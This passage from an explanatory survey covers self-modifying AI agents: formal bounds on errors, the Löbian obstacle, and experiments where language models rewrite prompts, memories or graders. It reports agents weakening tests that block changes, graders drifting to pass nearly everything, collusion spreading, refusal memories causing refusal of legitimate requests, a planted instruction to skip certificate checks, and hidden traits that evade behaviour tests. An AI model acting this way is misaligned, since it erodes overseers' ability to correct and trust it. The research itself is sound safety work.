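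This resolves the dilemma only for errors that the designers let evidence correct. The pool of utility functions and the rule that assigns their probabilities are now the fixed part of the agent's goal. If the ideal isn't in the pool, or if the rule counts the wrong things as evidence, a realistic agent will defend those mistakes just as the chess agent defends its wish to win. The formula also doesn't prevent rigging, since the agent may be able to choose a history in which an easily satisfied U looks probable.

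Self-modification can also reduce exploration. Agents often have to try actions that look worse to find out whether they are, and some designers make them do so at random. An agent will usually calculate that these experiments lower its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop experimenting, and so lose some of the evidence that could show it was wrong.

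### How small errors can grow

The proof that a realistic agent is safe assumes that it always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study slightly imperfect agents. They measure how much less value an agent can expect to collect from step t onwards than the best available policy would, with discounting starting at step t. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 100 when γ is 0.99.

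Consider first an agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function with an error of up to ε in every situation. Its estimate of a plan's total value can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), and its loss is at most twice that:

2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 2 out of 100. It doesn't grow over time, because the agent protects its slightly wrong utility function as carefully as it would protect the right one.

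An agent with the right utility function may instead make small errors in choosing actions. Tětek and colleagues let it settle for any action whose expected total value is within ε of the best. Since its actions include choosing its own future policy, its loss after t steps can reach

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This happens because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1. If the agent tolerates a loss of ε at step 1, it also tolerates a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With the same numbers as before, the tolerated loss is 0.027 at step 100, 1.5 at step 500 and 31 at step 800, and it reaches the full 100 at step 918.

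For example, the agent could install a policy that does its job for 917 steps and achieves nothing after that. Judged from step 1, the loss is slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it. An agent that couldn't modify itself and chose an action within 0.01 of the best in every situation would still be within 0.01 of the best at step 918. Self-modification lets the agent commit itself at step 1 to a mistake it would have rejected at step 918.

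A lower discount factor makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.9, the agent can lose everything by step 67. The bound also holds only on average. If a certain signal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at the first step, a policy that responds to it by failing forever loses less than 0.01 in expectation, so the agent might accept that policy too.

The agent's discounting makes the loss small, and if people really care that little about what happens after 917 steps, the loss doesn't matter. But designers often use a discount factor because planning for the distant future is too difficult, and they would still mind if the agent stopped working.

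These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues stress that an imperfect agent won't necessarily do this badly, and an agent whose errors were random would be unlikely to concentrate them in one collapse. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, although they suspect that a more limited agent could achieve almost the same over a long period. They assume, too, that nobody corrects the agent. If an overseer could restore it to its original standard every 100 steps, the bound would never rise above 0.027, but the agent would have to allow this.

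Nor are all errors of knowledge as cheap as errors in the utility function. If the agent chooses perfectly but its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to ε, Tětek and colleagues bound its loss by

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This bound doesn't grow over time either, but with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is 99.5 out of 100 from the start, and the true worst case is at least half of that. The bound falls to 2 only when the error is down to about 0.0001.

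The results are a problem for Dearnaley's argument. A finite agent should revise itself because it makes mistakes, but choosing a revision is also an action, and small mistakes in that choice can do the agent lasting harm.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent could guard against bad revisions by requiring a proof first, but what it has to prove makes this difficult. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, rewrites its code only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

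An agent about to build a smarter successor can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, an idea MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls the Vingean principle. For example, it might try to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It wants to build B, which is faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. B will act only when T proves that the action is safe, so A needs to know that if T proves an action safe, it is safe. This looks trivial, since A relies on T for all its own decisions. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents A from proving it. In symbols, where □φ means "T proves φ":

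if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can already prove S. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle.

The proof uses a sentence S, which T can construct, that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves S. T can then also prove that it proves S. From these two facts it can prove φ.
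2. By assumption, T accepts that if it proves φ, then φ is true. T can therefore conclude that if it proves S, then φ is true.
3. That conclusion is S itself, so T has now proved S.
4. Since T has proved S, step 1 gives a proof of φ.

If A could vouch for B's judgement about every action, A could prove that every action was safe, including burning down Alice's house, so its proofs would be worthless.

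An agent can vouch for a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose the axiom system T_100 can prove that T_99 is reliable, T_99 can prove the same of T_98, and so on. An agent that starts with T_100 can then approve a line of successors, but each has weaker axioms than the last, and the line ends after 100 generations. Convergence may take any number of revisions, and an agent that is trying to improve shouldn't have to give up part of its ability to reason each time.

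The problem extends beyond mathematical proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences like S. It proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Ways round the obstacle

Simply letting an agent trust its successors causes a different problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that such an agent can put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose somebody has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or make sure that a later successor does, so it needn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody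 ever presses it.

*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems, describes two technical constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The post doesn't present them as definitive, partly because Löb's theorem still limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting the successor's role. If the successor, B, only proves theorems and the original agent, A, takes all the actions, A doesn't have to approve every judgement B might make. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Alice's assistant might be free to improve its theorem prover but not the rule that turns proofs into actions. The assistant would be safer, but it could never correct a fault in that rule.

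Another approach replaces proof with probability, since an agent may only need to expect that its successor will choose well. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests but does not prove that a system that weighs informal mathematical arguments could trust itself without contradiction.

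In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some positive theorems about updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its present situation. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a single policy that covers every situation it might meet. Self-modification then offers no behaviour that the agent couldn't have chosen anyway, so it has no reason to modify itself as long as its success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks.

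That theorem largely avoids the problem, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self. Demski and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent makes one decision at a time and doesn't know what it will decide later. This version assumes that each modification changes only one decision and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A finite agent usually doesn't know this, and they hope to relax the assumption by building on logical induction.

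They also point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. Trial and error corrects many ordinary mistakes but is of limited use here.

Even a complete solution wouldn't show that revision leads to U*, because these theorems are meant to show that an agent will approve of successors that share its goals and methods, whether or not the goals are right.

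### When the updating rule changes

Banach's theorem assumes that the agent applies the same contraction every time. Suppose instead that k, the share of the error that remains after a revision, starts at 0.8 and grows by 3% per revision. This might happen if the agent gave slightly more weight each time to its own earlier conclusions and slightly less to what people told it. For simplicity, assume that revisions add no new errors.

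| Revisions so far | k for the next revision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 0.98 |

The error shrinks until k passes 1, at n = 8, and then grows. After 16 revisions it is almost back to its starting value. Under the original rule, it was guaranteed to be below 0.03 by then.

The process also looks most settled just before the error starts to grow. If the errors all lie in the same direction, the eighth revision changes the utility function by only 0.006. An agent that still believed k was 0.8 would divide this by 1 − k and conclude that its error before the revision was at most about 0.03, when it was actually 0.39. The same calculation with the current k of 0.984 gives the right answer. An agent that changes its updating rule therefore has to measure k again after each change, and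 once k exceeds 1, the calculation no longer gives a bound.

Keeping k below 1 doesn't guarantee convergence if the fixed point also moves. Suppose every rule the agent adopts has k = 0.8, but each new rule has a fixed point 0.01 further along the scale than the last. The agent stays within about 0.05 of the current fixed point, so at every stage it could truthfully report that it had nearly converged. After 100 revisions, however, that point has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

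Switching between two rules can prevent convergence even when each rule converges by itself. Suppose Alice's assistant has an error c about cooking and an error t about travel. Rule A corrects travel completely but bases its new estimate for cooking on the old estimate for travel, which gives cooking an error of 2t. Rule B corrects cooking completely but gives travel an error of 2c. Using either rule twice in a row removes both errors, so each rule reaches U* from any starting point. But if the assistant starts with c = 0 and t = 0.1 and alternates between the rules, rule A gives cooking an error of 0.2, rule B then gives travel an error of 0.4, and rule A gives cooking an error of 0.8. The error doubles with every step.

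This can happen because each rule is a contraction only under its own measure of distance. Rule A always reduces the total error if errors about travel count four times as much as errors about cooking, and rule B does so if those weights are reversed. So even if each rule is proven to converge on its own, an agent that keeps changing its rule may not. The agent will converge if all the rules share one fixed point and are contractions under one measure, with a single k below 1.

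### Can feedback still correct the agent?

An agent that rewrites how it learns may also lose the ability to learn from a limited amount of feedback. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that whether this happens depends on capacity, which they measure by the largest number of examples that the hypotheses available to the agent could label in every possible way.

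Suppose Alice's assistant tries to predict from a dish's spiciness whether she will like it, and she has tried 21 dishes, all of different spiciness. If it considers only rules with a single cut-off, such as "she likes everything milder than this", it can produce just 42 of the about two million possible sets of answers. Finding a rule that fits all her answers would therefore be good evidence that it had learned something. If it instead uses polynomials with powers up to 20, it can fit any answers, even random ones, so a perfect fit would be no evidence about whether she will like the next dish.

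Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from a finite number of examples if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the capacity of the set of all beliefs it could reach through its modifications. Each modification may look like an improvement, because a more flexible model fits the existing data at least as well, but a long series of them can destroy the guarantee. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension. Changing the learning algorithm doesn't restore the guarantee if the capacity is unlimited.

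The proof that the collapse occurs uses an agent whose utility function directly rewards extra capacity, which is a rather convenient assumption. Without such a reward, the agent might never expand that far, but only an imposed limit would guarantee that it didn't.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human correction. Training on people's feedback works only if the agent generalises from the cases they correct. An agent with enough capacity could fit each correction as an isolated exception and behave as before everywhere else. People could then no longer steer it, even though it might never have refused a correction.

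Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if the new version stays within a fixed limit on capacity and beats the old one on separate test data by a large enough margin. Suppose the error rate measured on the test data can be off by up to 0.03 for any version, and the designers want each change to bring a real improvement of at least 0.02. The new version's measured error rate must then be at least 0.08 lower than the old one's, because the measurement could be 0.03 too low for the new version and 0.03 too high for the old one. If the agent starts with an error rate of 0.3 and the best it could reach within the capacity limit is 0.1, it can make at most ten such changes.

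Unlike a check on the size of recent revisions, this makes it highly likely that every accepted change is a real improvement, but only in predicting the test data. The proof assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences what Alice likes. If her answers are systematically mistaken, the agent will also get better at predicting the mistakes.

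The agent may also want to weaken the tests, since they block changes it would otherwise make. Wang and colleagues say the tests must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same limit on capacity. Whatever checks those changes also needs protection, and the researchers don't claim to have solved this regress.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that systems that can modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, and that advances in program verification and language models make this worth revisiting. How much this would help depends on what the proof must show. If a test only computes a number, such as the highest power in a polynomial, and compares it with a limit, the agent can prove directly that a rewritten test still enforces that limit. If the test accepts any modification that the agent's own axioms prove safe,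 the agent must prove that whatever those axioms prove safe really is safe, which Löb's theorem rules out.

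## Experiments with language models that revise themselves

Researchers have run many revision processes on language models, for between one and a hundred rounds. A process may change the model's answers, its memory, its written instructions or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). No experiment measures distance from U*, because nobody has U* to compare with. Researchers instead measure how far a model has moved from where it started, how it scores on safety tests, or whether it still has a trait they planted. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey this work and find little evidence about systems that revise their own improvement procedure and then keep using the revised version.

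### Drift from the starting point

In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, revised its own answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, with no change to its weights. A third of the tasks were programming problems, a third school mathematics, and a third questions that invite common misconceptions. After each round, the system scored the answer against a reference solution, checked it against rules such as a ban on invented facts, and used the results to write a prompt for the next attempt.

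The system also calculated a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answers with the first ones:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × wording.

Each term is zero if nothing has changed. "Structure" covers features such as length and layout, and "distribution" covers shifts in the overall spread of recent answers. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgments about which changes counted as drift and set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

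| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds. Truthfulness improved least, and more than half of the violations of truthfulness rules involved invented facts.

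These are real gains in quality, but reference solutions helped produce them, and an agent revising its values has no such solutions. The low drift is also hard to interpret, because the system stopped working on any task whose drift passed 0.44, which limited how high the averages could go. Sahoo and colleagues expect that a model without these safeguards would drift much more, but they didn't test one, so the safeguards may have made little difference. It is also unclear how often revision converges, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another.

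Even a perfect drift index would measure a model's distance from its starting point rather than from the ideal utility function. A model that corrects a false answer has drifted. If a utility function starts with an error of 0.3 and moves by at most 0.1, its final error is between 0.2 and 0.4. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index may not reveal a fault that was there from the beginning.

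### Instructions that a model writes for itself

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model reads before each conversation. It can state values as well as tasks, so a model that rewrites its own system prompt comes closer to revising its U_n. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models released in 2024 and 2025 do this, starting from an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the model to improve itself in some runs, told it to make itself happier in others, and gave it no goal in others still. Nearly all of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

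The models' stated values were fairly stable. In the runs without a goal, an average of 63% of a run's prompts contained words related to honesty, and 91% contained words related to helpfulness. None of these 134 prompts contained words about domination, deception or seeking power. That is encouraging, but the test covers only what the models wrote about themselves, not how they behaved. Among the odd changes, GPT-4o, when told to make itself happier, had stopped referring to itself as an AI by the tenth round and ended up writing lines such as "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy".

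To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test their own prompts and generated new answers under the old and new versions. The same model then chose the better answer while running under the old prompt, without being told which version had produced which answer. Stroganov counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. The last three columns of the table come from this audit, which covered the runs in which models were asked to make improvements.

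| Model | Runs it ended itself, out of 9 | Drafts it rejected | New version better | New version worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, ended two of its nine runs. It was no longer available when the audit took place.

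Most of the two Claude models' improvements came from their first version. They made only six later changes between them. Two were better, two were worse and two made no clear difference, so stopping early was reasonable. GPT-5.1 kept making its prompts longer, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers that the old prompts produced.

GPT-4o reversed its verdict in all 20 comparisons when the answers swapped places, so it was apparently choosing by position. A judge that chose at random would have reversed about half of its verdicts. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may have been unable to tell them apart. Either would help explain why it was still revising when Stroganov extended one run to 101 rounds. In one of those rounds, it announced a "remarkable evolution" after replacing words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" without changing the prompt's structure.

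Whether the process appears to converge also depends on how distance is measured. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical GPT-4o prompt were new each time, so the wording never settled, although the audit found no effect on the quality of the answers. In Grok-4's improvement runs, by contrast, late revisions often added a single phrase, such as "health literacy", to an otherwise unchanged prompt. The wording had nearly converged, yet Grok-4 never marked any of those runs as finished.

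A model that declares itself finished might still make further changes if restarted, so the declaration doesn't show that it has reached a fixed point. The decision to stop also depended on the instructions. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal, but in only 7 of the 18 that asked for improvement. Each model judged its own revisions in the audit, so the audit would have missed any blind spot shared by the old and new versions.

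### When the grader changes too

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described an early method for training a model on its own judgments of its answers. If those judgments contain a consistent mistake, training can reinforce it, and the model's scores may rise anyway.

In one of several experiments that Pu and colleagues describe, models trained on their own output wrote increasingly favourable reviews of their code while the code got worse. In another, one part of a system invented problems for another part to solve, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In a third, an agent's skills and the metric for grading its reports changed together. When the researchers removed the metric's fixed reference points, it eventually passed almost every report. A separate score for the agent's skills did improve, so the agent may have become better at something, but the metric could no longer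 measure that improvement.

It is possible to separate the two effects by grading the new work with the old metric. If W is the work and M is the metric,

M_n(W_n) − M_0(W_0) = [M_0(W_n) − M_0(W_0)] + [M_n(W_n) − M_0(W_n)].

The first bracket measures the change in the work, and the second measures the change in the grading. For example, suppose the pass rate for reports rises from 60% to 99%, but the old grader would pass only 62% of the new reports. Then 2 points of the apparent gain come from better reports and 37 from easier grading. Pu and colleagues recommend testing the same candidates with both versions of a grader and with a protected reference that the agent can't edit. Because of Goodhart's law, the reference needs to be correct as well as fixed.

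### Experience and safety

An agent can also change without training, by saving notes about past tasks and consulting them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, even when they used strong models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents also introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

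Pu and colleagues varied the memories of a GPT-4o agent that used websites over 106 steps, while keeping its weights and the tests the same. Memories of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made unsafe actions rarer, but also made the agent refuse legitimate requests more often. If the researchers had counted only unsafe actions, the refusal memories would have looked like a pure improvement.

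In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), another experiment in the survey, agents played coordination games and learned from one another by imitating whatever had earned rewards. Collusion spread among them, which benefited individual agents but defeated the purpose of the game. The researchers designed the games themselves, so the result shows that collusion can spread this way but not how often it would.

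Later experience doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Pu and colleagues describe an attack on Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both its method of solving tasks and its method of improving itself. The attackers gave it practice tasks involving websites with self-signed certificates, which software normally rejects because nobody else has vouched for them. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. Skipping the check need not lower the score on a clean task, so feedback from those tasks may not correct the mistake.

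Other experiments have made models safer. Pu and colleagues also describe SIGMA, a method in which a model writes tasks and grading criteria based on its developer's published rules for its behaviour, then trains on its own grades. One round improved the tested safety behaviour and preserved the model's general abilities. Another method, ReSI, put four models through one to three successful rounds of safety training. Each round kept the candidate with the largest safety gain, provided it still followed instructions and helped with harmless requests nearly as well as the initial model.

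ReSI takes a useful precaution by comparing each version with the initial model. If each version could be 2 points less helpful than the one before, helpfulness could fall by 40 points over 20 rounds. Applying the same 2-point limit relative to the initial model caps the total loss at 2 points. But one to three rounds are too few to show that the gains would last. Suppose some other safety problem grew by 1 percentage point per round, and the test could detect only changes of 5 points or more. The test would miss the change after three rounds, but after 30 the problem would be 30 points worse.

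### Traits passed from one model to the next

Longer experiments follow a trait through a chain of models, each trained on text written by the one before. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. In most of the experiments, every cycle began with a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

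The traits usually persisted or faded. When the models trained on documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The definition of growth was fairly strict, requiring a score at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait, in the fourth cycle or later. Growth was also fragile: superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When traits did grow, the models often became incoherent, and some of the optimistic ones eventually replied almost entirely in emojis.

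An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Repeating such an operation can't cause runaway growth, but it can't correct errors either. With enough training text, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles. The result in these runs depended on which trait the researchers had planted, so retraining didn't behave like a contraction, which would bring different starting points to the same result, and it wasn't moving towards any particular ideal.

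Traits grew much more often when each cycle continued training the latest model instead of restarting from the original. In these experiments, Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew over successive cycles, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Restarting each time mostly prevented this, and in the one configuration where a trait still grew, it stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting continual training as a defence, although restarting would also discard any improvement that the new training data didn't carry forward. They also assume that people always prefer the newest model's answers, whereas real users might object before a trait became extreme.

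Bias can grow without this built-in preference. In another experiment that Pu and colleagues report, Llama 3.1 8B's bias between left-leaning and right-leaning news grew over three updates, and grew more with model-written text than with the same amount of real text.

A trait can also survive when the training text never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then asked them to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter kept only replies made up entirely of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these replies and produced numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

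When asked to choose an animal, the first model in each of the three chains mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. The researchers had chosen two of the chains because an unusually large share of their replies passed the filter, so other chains might lose the preference faster.

The preference could also persist without appearing in the models' replies. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models didn't mention owls in any of 180 replies, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. When they added this shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its replies under the same conditions. A test of behaviour alone would have suggested that training had removed the preference.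 Gillen worries about hidden faults of this kind.

In the tenth generation, this internal trace was still 57.5% as strong as in the first models. From the first generation to the tenth, it shrank roughly in proportion to k^(−0.11), where k is the generation number. Under that formula, each doubling of the number of generations removes only about 7% of the remaining trace. The trace would still be at 45% after 100 generations, and it would take roughly 80 million generations to fall below 10%. Its limit would be zero, but no real series of models would get close. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the owl preference is slowly disappearing or will settle above zero.
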